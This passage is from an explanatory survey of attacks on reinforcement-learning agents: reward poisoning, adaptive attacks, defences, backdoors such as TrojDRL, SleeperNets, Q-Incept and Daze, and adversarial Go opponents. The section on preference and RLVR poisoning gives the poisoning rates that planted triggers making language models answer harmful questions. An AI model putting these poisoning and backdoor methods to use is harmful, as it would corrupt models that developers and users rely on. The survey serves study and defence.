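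The attacker has to falsify rewards less often over time because the victim learns. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns while learning than it would by always following the best policy. Many standard methods guarantee that average regret tends to zero, and researchers call an agent with this property a no-regret learner. The guarantee makes the agent reliable when rewards are genuine, but it also helps the attacker. Under the false rewards the best policy is π†, so a no-regret learner departs from π† less and less often, leaving fewer rewards to falsify.

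In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, such attacks made a no-regret learner adopt the target policy while the average cost per step fell towards zero. Attacks that also altered the target actions worked, but their total cost grew in proportion to time.

### How large the false rewards must be

The results so far assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount. A real attacker may be more limited, for example when the rewards are user ratings that can't exceed five stars. Zhang and colleagues analyse an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ while the victim trains with Q-learning.

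An attacker who adds Δ to every reward raises the agent's return by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can do more than this in the long run: every Q-value ends up within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value. The attacker can push the best action down by that much and a rival up by that much, so if the gap between them is more than twice as large, their order can't change. That gives a lower threshold,

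Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) × (smallest gap, in any state, between the best and second-best Q-values).

Below Δ₁, the victim eventually learns its own best policy whatever the attacker does. They also prove that a target policy is achievable above

Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) × (largest gap, in any state the attacker cares about, by which the target action trails).

For an investment agent with γ = 0.9 and a target of B, the gap is 2 in both formulas. Poisoning is therefore impossible with changes below 0.1 and possible with changes above 1.9. The theorems don't determine whether changes between those values are enough. In this simple case, the attacker can succeed with changes of just over 1, by lowering A's gain and raising B's.

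The two thresholds differ because of later rewards. The lower one allows for an attacker who makes later rewards look bad after the agent buys A and good after it buys B. The investment agent faces the same future whichever asset it buys, so a fixed change to the gains cannot do both. If the agent cared only about the next gain (γ = 0), later rewards would not matter and both thresholds would equal 1.

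Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. This isn't always possible, because if two investments are almost equally good, accurate rewards have to reflect that. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps, but it would not help against an attacker who can scale up the false rewards too.

The safety guarantee also applies only in the long run, to a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often and gives less and less weight to new experiences. An agent deployed after a fixed period of training may not have trained long enough for the guarantee to apply.

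### Attacks that adapt to the learner

A fixed attack reports the same false reward whenever the victim takes a given action in a given state. It may take an extremely long time to succeed, because the victim must visit a state before the attacker can change what it learns there.

Suppose the attacker wants to change the agent's choice at the far left of a corridor, and the agent has learned to walk right. The agent picks a direction at random in one step out of ten, so it moves left with probability 0.05. Five left moves in a row happen about once in 3 million attempts, and ten in a row about once in 10 trillion. The expected time for the agent to reach the far left grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

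An adaptive attacker watches the victim's Q-values as they change and uses false rewards to lead it to the right place. Zhang and colleagues' version has three stages:

1. The attacker ranks the states where it wants to change the victim's choice, starting with the one farthest from the start.
2. It rewards each step towards the first of these states and penalises each step away, by just enough to put the step it wants at the top of the victim's ranking.
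3. When the victim arrives, the attacker does the same for the target action there, and then moves on to the next state on the list without disturbing the choices already changed.

The victim no longer needs to find the far end of the corridor by luck. Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid worlds the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the number of states the attacker targets is at most proportional to the logarithm of the total. Each additional target state can multiply the bound on steps by the ratio of the number of actions to the exploration rate. That ratio is 20 in the corridor example, so five target states would multiply the bound by 3.2 million.

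A faster attack also requires larger changes to the rewards. With a learning rate of 0.01, each experience moves a Q-value by one hundredth of the difference between the old estimate and the new evidence, so raising a Q-value by 1 in a single step takes a false reward of 100.

In the experiments, the victim walked along a chain of five squares, losing 0.1 per move and earning 1 at the goal on the right. The attacker wanted it to keep walking into the wall at the left end. The lower threshold was 0.0069 and the upper threshold was 0.132. With a limit of 0.2, a fixed attack needed 9,430 steps on average before the victim's choices matched the target. With a limit of 1, the adaptive attack needed 30 steps and an improved version needed 13. Fixed attacks gained little from the higher limit, so most of the speedup came from adaptation. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed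 ones.

Attacks also succeeded at 0.1, below the upper threshold, so that threshold is sufficient but not necessary for success. The victims in these experiments had a constant learning rate of 0.9, which does not meet the conditions of the long-run theorems. At this rate, each update almost replaces the old estimate with the latest experience, which makes quick attacks unusually easy.

The evidence that fixed attacks need exponentially many steps is also weaker than the proof for adaptive ones. The theory gives only an upper limit on the number of steps a fixed attack needs, so someone might still find a faster one. The best fixed attacks that Zhang and colleagues could find took exponentially longer as they lengthened the chain from 3 to 12 squares.

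### Environments that resist poisoning

In the examples so far, the victim kept a separate value estimate for each action, so the attacker could change one without affecting the others. Agents that face many states instead describe each state and action by a list of features and learn how much each feature is worth. A false reward for one action then changes the estimated value of every action with similar features.

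In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) use this to work out exactly when an attack can succeed. They study linear decision processes, in which the reward and the next-state probabilities are each weighted sums of features. An environment is attackable for a given π† if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes it follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the average amount of reward tampering per episode tends to zero.

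To test for this, they look for new feature weights that give the target action the largest possible lead ε over every alternative, in every state that π† visits. The new weights must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and stay within a size limit. If ε* is the largest lead that any such weights achieve, the environment is attackable if and only if

ε* > 0.

The investment agent shows how this can fail. Suppose it describes each asset by a single risk score, 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and learns one weight w, so that it expects a gain of w times the score. The true weight is 1. An attacker who wants the agent to choose B must leave B's gain at 3, which fixes w at 1 and leaves A ahead by 2, so ε* is −2. The agent cannot learn to prefer B whatever the attacker reports, because it prefers A if w is positive and C if w is negative.

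An attacker can make the agent choose C, but only by tampering continually. With w = −1, the agent expects −5, −3 and −1 and buys C. The attacker then has to report C's gain as −1 instead of 1 in every period, so the amount of tampering needed per period never falls. An attacker who can tamper indefinitely may still succeed in an environment that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust.

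One half of the proof extends the argument that the attacker need only change rewards when the learner departs from π†. If ε* is positive, the attacker reports rewards based on the new weights whenever the learner departs from π†, and the true rewards otherwise. The learner sees a consistent environment in which π† is best, so it departs from π† ever more rarely. The other half, for negative ε*, is a proof by contradiction. Suppose an attack succeeded with little manipulation against one particular standard learner. The learner's own estimates, in the states it kept visiting, would then supply weights that meet the conditions with a lead of at least zero, which is impossible when ε* is negative. A similar argument covers ε* = 0.

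To test the condition on nonlinear tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a network to describe three control tasks in approximately linear terms. The attacker wanted a two-legged runner to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that were vulnerable according to the condition and 100 that were robust, and attacked each description for up to 20,000 episodes.

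| Task | Vulnerable: victim adopted the attacker's goal | Robust: victim did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The condition predicted success very well and failure fairly well. A verdict of "robust" was wrong in 7 to 12 per cent of cases.

These tests also show a limit of the theory. The same task could test as vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, because the network learned a different description each time. Robustness therefore depends on the description as well as the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that a test result may not hold for the original environment. They consider only false rewards, so an agent that passes the test may still be vulnerable to attacks on its observations or on the outcomes of its actions.

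An owner who chooses a description that resists poisoning may also prevent the agent from adapting to real changes in the market. With the single risk score, an agent that can't learn to prefer B under attack also can't learn to prefer B if the market changes and B really becomes the best asset.

### Learning from rewards that may be false

A different defence lets the agent use poisoned rewards but account for the attacker when choosing its policy. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts its chosen policy π† ahead by a certain margin. Such an attack leaves a trace, because any rival action that the attacker had to push down ends up exactly one margin behind. Pushing it further would have required a larger change to the rewards.

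The agent can therefore list the suspicious actions and work out which true rewards could have led to the rewards it observes. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those possible true rewards.

The investment agent sees gains of 3.95 for A, 4.05 for B and 1 for C, and suspects that an attacker used a margin of 0.1. If there was an attack, B must be the target because it has the highest gain. A trails B by exactly 0.1, so its gain may have been altered. C trails by far more, so an attacker would have had no reason to change its gain. The true gains could therefore be 3.95 + x for A and 4.05 − x for B, where x is any number from 0 up. If the agent buys B more often than A, its worst-case earnings have no lower limit, because x could be arbitrarily large. If it buys them equally often, x cancels out and it earns 4 per period whatever x is. Buying A more often would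 reduce the worst case below 4, so the agent splits its purchases evenly between A and B.

The defended agent does earn 4, since the true gains are 5 and 3. An undefended agent would earn 3, and one trained on unpoisoned data would earn 5. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is always at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. The agent can calculate its score under the poisoned rewards, so it has a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true ones. They also prove that when actions do not affect the next state, as in this example, the defence removes roughly half of the loss, provided that the defended policy scores nearly as well as π† under the poisoned rewards.

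In a chain of four states where actions affect the next state, the defended policy scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy. This was clearly better than the attacker's policy but far from full recovery. In some environments the second result does not hold at all, and the defended agent may do worse than if it had followed the attacker's policy.

The agent also has to guess the margin. If it assumes at most 0.05 and the attacker used 0.1, it finds no suspicious actions, treats the rewards as honest and buys B every time, so the defence gives no protection. If it assumes too large a margin and nobody has attacked, it may hedge unnecessarily. An agent whose true gains were 3.95 and 4.05 would lose 0.05 per period by splitting its purchases.

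An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this by choosing a larger margin than the agent expects, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the agent still did better with the defence than without it, but the defence missed some suspicious actions because they no longer trailed by exactly the margin. Their method is best suited to small problems where the attacker wants to change the rewards as little as possible.

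### Poisoning human feedback

Developers often train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model, commonly with PPO, to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers often get this data from outside suppliers and cannot check all of it, so an attacker may be able to swap the "better" and "worse" labels in some pairs.

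Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, ask how few swaps will produce a target policy under DPO. Each comparison pulls the model's parameters in some direction during training, and training stops where the pulls balance. For a simple class of policies, they prove that swapping one label changes the total pull by a fixed amount, which does not depend on the current parameters. The attacker therefore needs a set of swaps whose effects add up to exactly what is missing for the pulls to balance at π†. If g is the unbalanced pull at π† before the attack, and β is a training setting that scales each comparison's effect, the number of swaps is at least

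‖g‖ / (2β).

With ‖g‖ = 20 and β = 0.1, for example, no attack with fewer than 100 swaps can reach the target exactly. The attacker may need more swaps, and cannot reach some targets at all, because it can only swap labels on existing pairs and the effects of those swaps may not add up to the right total. Yang and colleagues also give certificates that a certain number of swaps cannot succeed. Their result assumes that each swap has a fixed effect, so it does not extend to large language models, where the effect generally depends on the current parameters.

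The evidence for real models comes from experiments, most of which plant a backdoor with a trigger in the prompt and so test a narrower aim than a complete target policy. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful questions when the trigger was present. They corrupted both the worked examples that teach a model to follow instructions and the preference pairs used in a later stage of training. The 24,500 worked examples included 4,500 refusals, and the first column below gives the share of those refusals that they corrupted.

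| Refusal examples corrupted | Preference pairs corrupted | Method in the second stage | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | DPO | Almost none |
| None | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | None | Reward model and PPO | Almost none |
| None | 5% | Reward model and PPO | Very few |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model and PPO | The attack succeeded |

Corrupting 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model give harmful answers over 90 per cent of the time before the second stage, preference training. Clean preference training then appeared to remove this behaviour. In the last row, corrupted preferences that did almost nothing alone brought it back, which suggests that clean training had only suppressed it. A developer who tested each stage separately would have judged both attacks harmless. The results for attacks on DPO alone and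 on the reward model alone come from the smallest model, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

Other experiments used different fractions. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and an attack that worked by swapping 0.3 per cent of the labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports results for a model that handles both images and text, with 8 per cent of its DPO data poisoned. On two of the three tasks, the effect was already strong after the second pass through the data and remained stable through the fifth.

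But *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a weaker effect despite using more poison. With 10 per cent of the training pairs poisoned, two models learned to rate the attacker's answer above the alternative on nearly all the poisoned pairs. They produced what the attacker wanted much less reliably when they wrote their own answers to new prompts.

One possible explanation is that DPO trains a model on the comparison between two answers, not on how likely it is to write either. Suppose a model would write the attacker's answer once in 1,000 attempts and the alternative twice. If training cuts the alternative to once in 10,000, the model becomes ten times as likely to write the attacker's answer as the alternative, but still almost never writes it. The investment agent has only three actions and always takes the one it ranks highest, so the attack succeeds once B is at the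 top. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible answers, and moving one above another may leave both far from the top.

Training that does not rely on human judgement can also be poisoned. Developers increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes planting a backdoor through the data for such training, with almost no effect on how well the model learned its intended tasks. The automatic checker only verifies that answers are correct, so it does not detect tasks chosen to teach the model something else.

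## Attacks that fit more than one objective

A backdoor attack can fit all three objectives. The attacker changes what the agent learns, as in poisoning, but benefits only when the trigger appears after training. By then the agent's policy is fixed, and the trigger makes it take an action the attacker chose, as in evasion. Some attackers only want the trigger to make the agent fail, which is denial of service.

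Several other attacks fit more than one objective. Most are easier to classify if one asks whether the attacker would have accepted a different failure and whether the victim's policy changed. For example, Nodari's false labels in Symbol World made the agent walk to a wrong symbol in every episode it failed. This was denial of service, although it resembles evasion, because the attacker had not picked the symbol and would have accepted any failure.

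### Planting a backdoor with false rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted some of the first backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents. The agents played six Atari games, and the trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. During training, the attacker added the patch to some frames and replaced the reward for the agent's next action with 1 if it was the target action and −1 if it was not. In a stronger version, the attacker also picked the action, so that the agent tried the target action on half of the patched frames. Patching 20,000 of the 80 million training frames (0.025 per cent) was enough to make the agents choose the target action at least 99 per cent of the time when they saw the patch. Without the patch, they played about as well as normal agents.

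Another version of the attack had no target action. On every patched frame, the attacker picked a random action and gave the agent a reward of 1 for it, which taught the agent to act at random whenever it saw the patch. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, this agent lost a life after 20 patched frames on average, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. The agent trained with a target action lasted 24 frames, and a normal agent shown the same patch lasted 723. The damage was almost the same with or without a target action.

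Fixed bonuses of 1 and −1 fail in some tasks. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove this with two small examples. In one, the target action reduces the agent's later reward by more than the bonus can make up for. In the other, the agent can reach its goal by a fast or a slow route, and the bonuses for obeying the trigger make the total reward higher on the slow route. The agent then does its normal task badly, which may reveal the attack.

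Their own attack makes the false reward depend on what comes next. Let V(s′) be the return the agent expects from the next state. If the agent sees the trigger and takes the target action, the attacker reports a reward of

1 − γV(s′),

and for any other action

0 − γV(s′).

The agent adds γV(s′), its discounted estimate of future reward, to each reward it receives. The target action therefore has a value of exactly 1 and every other action a value of 0, however harmful the target action is.

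Suppose the attacker wants the investment agent to buy C whenever a certain unrelated share shows an odd price. The agent expects a return of 50 from the next period on, which is worth 45 now after discounting. On a triggered record, the attacker reports a gain of −44 if the agent bought C and −45 if it bought A or B, so buying C is worth 1 in total and buying A or B is worth 0. But the triggered state is now worth only 1 instead of 50, which would make the purchase just before it look like a mistake. The attacker therefore raises the gain reported for that earlier purchase from 5 to 49.1. Adding the 0.9 that the triggered state contributes gives 50, the same as before the attack. The agent's estimates for normal market conditions do not change, and it keeps buying A.

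A real attacker does not know V(s′), so in SleeperNets the attacker lets the agent finish an episode, estimates the values from the recorded rewards, and alters a few randomly chosen steps before the agent trains on them. In six simulated tasks, including highway driving and Bitcoin trading, the agents took the target action every time they saw the trigger and kept at least 96.5 per cent of their normal return. With the older method, which uses fixed bonuses and does not control the agent's actions, the agent in the highway task took the target action only 57 per cent of the time when it saw the trigger. In car racing the rate was 73 per cent, but the agent lost almost three quarters of its normal return.

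### Backdoors that need no unusual rewards

Reported gains of −44 and 49.1 stand out in a task where real gains lie between 1 and 5. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) describes an attack that keeps every reward within its natural range and falsifies the agent's record of its own actions.

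The Q-Incept attack selects steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. For the investment agent, a record of buying A under normal prices and gaining 5 becomes a record of buying C under the odd price and gaining 5. The attacker also adds the trigger to steps where the agent did badly but leaves the recorded action unchanged, which teaches the agent that other actions lead to poor results when the trigger is present.

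Relabelling matters most when the target action has bad long-term consequences. Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, which is worth 9 when γ is 0.9. If no reward can exceed 1, a bonus can raise the target action's value to at most 1. After relabelling, the agent also credits the target action with the later rewards, for a total of 10, and prefers it.

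In the game Frogger, with 0.3 per cent of training steps poisoned and all rewards kept in range, Q-Incept made the agent move down on every triggered frame. SleeperNets never did so under the same limits but reached 46 per cent with a third as many poisoned steps, so its result in this game is erratic. In a separate test on a network-defence task, Q-Incept succeeded 93 per cent of the time, while a version without the relabelling stayed below 5 per cent, which supports the explanation. Q-Incept was less successful in highway merging, where it reached only 62 per cent with 10 per cent of the steps poisoned.

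The latest attack in this line, Daze, does not need access to rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a simulator that others use to train robots. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the agent's observations. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action, shows the true state and lets the agent continue. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions work poorly in almost any task, so the agent gets more reward by taking the target action, even though every reward correctly reflects what happened in the simulator. In the investment task, each random purchase would gain 3 on average instead of 5.

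With the trigger on 1 per cent of steps, three kinds of simulated robot took the target action on 92 to 99 per cent of triggered observations. Without the trigger, two of them earned about as much reward as unpoisoned robots, and the third, HalfCheetah, earned 6 per cent less. In these tests the trigger was an artificial marker attached to the observation, but the team also used visual triggers with depth cameras on real robots. One wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection safely, but drove straight ahead and crashed when the trigger was present. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports another backdoor on a real robot, with a trigger that an attacker can print.

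Planting any of these backdoors is poisoning, because the agent learns a policy that the attacker has partly chosen. Showing the trigger later is evasion if the attacker wants the target action, because it leaves the policy unchanged. The random-action version of TrojDRL serves denial of service, because its attacker chose what the agent would learn only as a way to make it lose, and would have accepted any other way.

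Some backdoors do not involve learning. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one that an attacker writes directly into the parameters of a trained network, and another whose trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. "Backdoor" therefore names a technique, which is not enough to identify the attack's objective. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) notes that the trigger may cause a sharp fall in return or a persistent target action.

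### Misbehaviour in one chosen state

The attacker doesn't need a trigger if they know in advance where the agent should misbehave. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, compare this to a car that drives well everywhere except on one road. They attacked Atari agents by changing the pixels of some training observations, but not the actions or rewards.

Each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its training error. The attacker works out a second direction, the one that would make the wanted action more likely in the chosen state, and adjusts the training images until the two directions agree as closely as possible. If g is the first direction and h the second, the attacker minimises

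1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A step that improves the agent's play then also teaches it the wanted action. The attacker has to recompute the changes as the network learns, because the victims used PPO, which discards old experience.

In Breakout, changing each colour value by at most one brightness step out of 255 could induce any of the four possible actions in the chosen state without reducing overall performance. But that state mattered little, and normal agents had no strong preference among the actions. Seaquest was a harder test, since normal agents chose "up, right and fire" 72 per cent of the time in the chosen state. The table shows how often agents took the wanted action in that state after the attacker altered a quarter of the training observations. A normal agent's average reward was 1,696.

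| Wanted action | Normal agent | Changes of up to 1 step | Changes of up to 8 steps | Average reward, up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1% | 77% | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 0.05% | 30% | 66% | 858 |
| Up and right | 6% | 76% | 88% | 2,139 |

The attack worked, but the harm spread beyond one state. Agents that learned to go left or down lost almost half of their normal reward. Only agents that learned to go "up and right", which is the normal choice without firing, lost no reward.

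An attack that trains an agent to take a chosen action in one state is poisoning with a target policy that covers only that state. It resembles evasion, but nobody tampers with the agent after training, and the agent's own policy prescribes the action. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the agent reaches that state. Foley and colleagues also tested a watermark over a quarter of the screen, which made Breakout agents take the attacker's chosen action at least 97 per cent of the time. That is an ordinary backdoor, because someone has to show the agent the watermark. If the attacker wants a car to crash on a particular road, whatever action causes it, the objective is denial of service limited to one place.

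### Training that only ruins the agent

According to Foley and colleagues, many earlier attacks on training had the cruder aim of stopping the agent from learning anything useful. Papers usually call these attacks poisoning, but their objective is denial of service, since the attacker has no target policy.

Suppose an attacker shuffles the gains in the investment agent's records, so that A, B and C all seem to earn about 3. The agent will settle on whichever asset comes out slightly ahead by chance. If each is equally likely, its return will be 50, 30 or 10, with an average of 30. An agent that an attacker has taught to buy B also returns 30. Average returns therefore don't distinguish the two attacks, but the difference matters to an attacker who owns B, because only the second attack reliably makes the agent buy it.

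Even a crude method can ruin training. Zhang and colleagues did it by accident when they perturbed the Hopper robot's training steps as an attempted defence. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the moves available to agents that learn poker and other games by playing against themselves. Well-chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a small poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531 states. The agents did not recover with longer training.

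A failed backdoor can look like denial of service. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to HalfCheetah for comparison with Daze, the robot took the target action on only 20 per cent of triggered observations, but its normal return fell from 1,736 to 604. An owner would see that the robot runs badly but might never suspect that the attacker wanted it to make a particular movement.

Tampering that seems to have no effect might also matter later. Suppose an attacker poisons some of a language model's training examples, and they have little effect alone. If the developer then adds clean examples that happen to show when the model should not misbehave, the model might learn from the contrast to associate the bad behaviour with a trigger. In that case, the effect of the poisoned data alone would be a poor guide to the attacker's objective.

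### Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

In a game, an attacker can defeat an agent without altering its observations, rewards or parameters. The attacker trains an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent until the opponent finds legal moves that the agent handles badly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Gleave and colleagues explored this in 2020 with simulated humanoids that competed against each other. The agents they attacked were below human level, so it was unclear whether stronger agents would also be vulnerable.

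*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack by a trained opponent on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo chooses its moves by searching ahead, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but the opponent still won 97.3 per cent of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Amateurs can beat this opponent. It wins against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo misjudges how vulnerable such a group is. The attack can succeed even when KataGo uses 10 million visits per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

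Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new opponents against each. The table gives the new opponents' win rates when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on positions from known attacks (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training in which attacker and victim took turns to improve | 42% |
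| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used to train them. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier opponents, but it could not reliably beat the newest one. Most of the new attacks again involved rings of stones, with differences that a human player would easily handle. One quite different attack led a late-2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

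All these programs learn by playing copies of themselves. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness and suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in a fighting game. The methods made agents harder to beat than training against a single fixed opponent did, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half of its games against every agent. Such differences may not show up in ordinary matches. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents of almost equal strength were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although each figure came from a single training run.

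Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's payoff R′ is therefore the negative of the victim's return, and the formulas for evasion and denial of service describe the same attack. Denial of service is the more informative label, because the attackers accepted whichever blunder their training found, whether it was a lost ring or two wasted stones. The two objectives differ when the attacker wants something other than a win. For example, a driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car to gain a few seconds is using evasion, because the driver would gain nothing from making the car crash.

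### A misleading partner during training

An attacker who controls another agent can also act while the victim is still learning. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study a victim that learns the best response to a peer, which may be a partner or a rival. The attacker changes only the peer's behaviour, tries to keep that change small, and does not falsify the victim's observations or rewards.

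Their small example can be illustrated with two robots, a victim and its peer. Each robot can go to the north or south gate, and the victim can also stay at home. The victim earns 1 if it meets its peer and a smaller reward r if it stays at home. The peer's usual policy is to always go north, so the victim should too. In this illustration, r is 0.7 and the attacker wants staying at home to be better than any other choice by 0.1. If the peer goes north 60 per cent of the time and south the other 40 per cent, the victim's expected reward is 0.6 at the north gate, 0.4 at the south gate and 0.7 at home, so it learns to stay at home. When the peer later goes back to always going north, the victim still stays at home and loses 0.3 each time, unless it starts learning again.

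If r were 0.4, the attack would be impossible, because the peer must go to one of the gates at least half the time, so one gate is always worth at least 0.5. An attacker who could falsify rewards could still succeed by raising the reward for staying at home to 1.1. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable behaviour for the peer exists is NP-hard, so even finding this out may be hard in larger problems.

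This is poisoning because the victim learns a target policy that the attacker chose. Like the attacks on KataGo, it works only through another agent's moves, but KataGo's opponents had no target policy and left the victim's policy unchanged.

### Describing an attack in three parts

Stating an attack's objective, timing and channel separately resolves most of these disputes. The two right-hand columns of the table cover timing, and their entries are the channels the attacker uses at each stage.

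| Attack | What the attacker wants | Channel during training | Channel during deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, target action | A chosen action on cue | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions | Observations (the trigger) |
| TrojDRL, random actions | Failure on cue | Observations, rewards and actions | Observations (the trigger) |
| SleeperNets | A chosen action on cue | Stored observations and rewards | Observations (the trigger) |
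| Q-Incept | A chosen action on cue | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Observations (the trigger) |
| Daze | A chosen action on cue | Observations and the execution of actions | Observations (the trigger) |
| Foley and colleagues, one state | A chosen action in that state | Observations | None |
| Shuffled investment records | Any loss | Stored rewards | None |
| Opponents in Go | Any loss | None | Environment (the opponent's moves) |
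| Mohammadi and colleagues | A chosen policy | Environment (the peer's moves) | None |

The table also shows why neither evasion nor poisoning alone covers a backdoor with a target action. Poisoning changes the victim's policy and evasion leaves it fixed, whereas a backdoor attack changes the policy at one stage and leaves it fixed at the other.

Different people may also carry out the two stages of a backdoor attack. Someone who has taught the investment agent to buy C at an odd price could sell that knowledge to an owner of C, who wants the purchase, or to a business rival, who only wants the agent to lose money. The training data, the trigger and the agent's behaviour would be the same, but the owner's objective would be evasion and the rival's would be denial of service.

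## What the attacker has to know

Nodari does not spell out why denial of service should usually need less knowledge than evasion, but the argument is presumably this:

1. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail does not need any particular outcome.
2. Without a particular outcome to aim for, the attacker does not need a model of the victim.
3. Denial of service therefore needs the least knowledge.

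By definition, a denial-of-service attacker can accept any failure by the victim. Whether the attacker needs a model of the victim depends on how much damage they want to cause.

### Slight and serious damage

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can still send it noise. If the attacker scrambles the investment agent's price feed so badly that it buys A, B and C equally often, the agent gains 3 per period on average, 2 less than it would without the attack. An attacker who knew how to make it buy C every time would reduce its gain by 4. The difference was much larger for the simulated robot Ant. Random noise had little effect on it, but a trained attacker made it run in the wrong direction.

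The more damaging attacks all used gradients, action probabilities or many practice runs with the victim. Yamabe and colleagues also needed practice runs to steer robot arms, but no gradients, so steering the victim required about as much knowledge as crippling it.

Denial of service can require more knowledge of the victim's reward than evasion does. An attacker who trains on the negative of the victim's reward has to observe or guess that reward. An evasion attacker trains on their own payoff, such as whether a car reaches a certain address, and can calculate it without knowing what reward the car's maker used.

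Some attacks need very little information yet do more than add random noise. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies teams of cooperating agents. Most black-box attacks train a substitute for the victim's policy, which requires records of what the agents observed and did. The paper describes an effective attack for someone who sees the observations but not the actions, and another for someone who can add perturbations but can't read anything. These attacks support Nodari's claim better than random noise does, though only for teams.

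### Knowledge and access

An attacker may know the victim's policy, know how the environment behaves, or have access to a channel, and can have any one of these without the others. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey therefore lists what an attacker knows separately from what an attacker can do. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack needs all three.

Removing labels at random, as Nodari does, requires access but no knowledge of the policy or the environment. Nodari accepts that it is debatable whether the attacks in the thesis are black-box or gray-box. A dishonest employee of the data supplier could corrupt the investment agent's prices without knowing what kind of agent uses them. Even a rival who knew everything about the agent would need access to the price feed to forge them.

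A poisoning attacker may need to know little about the victim's policy, since the final policy does not exist when the attack begins. The attacker needs a target policy and access to training. How hard that access is to get depends on where the training data come from. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to push a product up an online shop's rankings. The seller may know very little about the market or the ranking algorithm, but anyone with an account has some access to training.

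### Attacks made on a copy

A perturbation made for one network often works on another network trained for the same task, a property called transferability. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim network can therefore train another network for the same task, compute perturbations on it, and apply them to the victim's inputs.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested adversarial perturbations on deep Q-networks that play Pong. At intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the victim network's replay memory and perturbed each one to make the network choose a randomly selected action other than its best one. One of their two techniques, which alters the most influential pixels, always succeeded. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations from both techniques also affected a second network.

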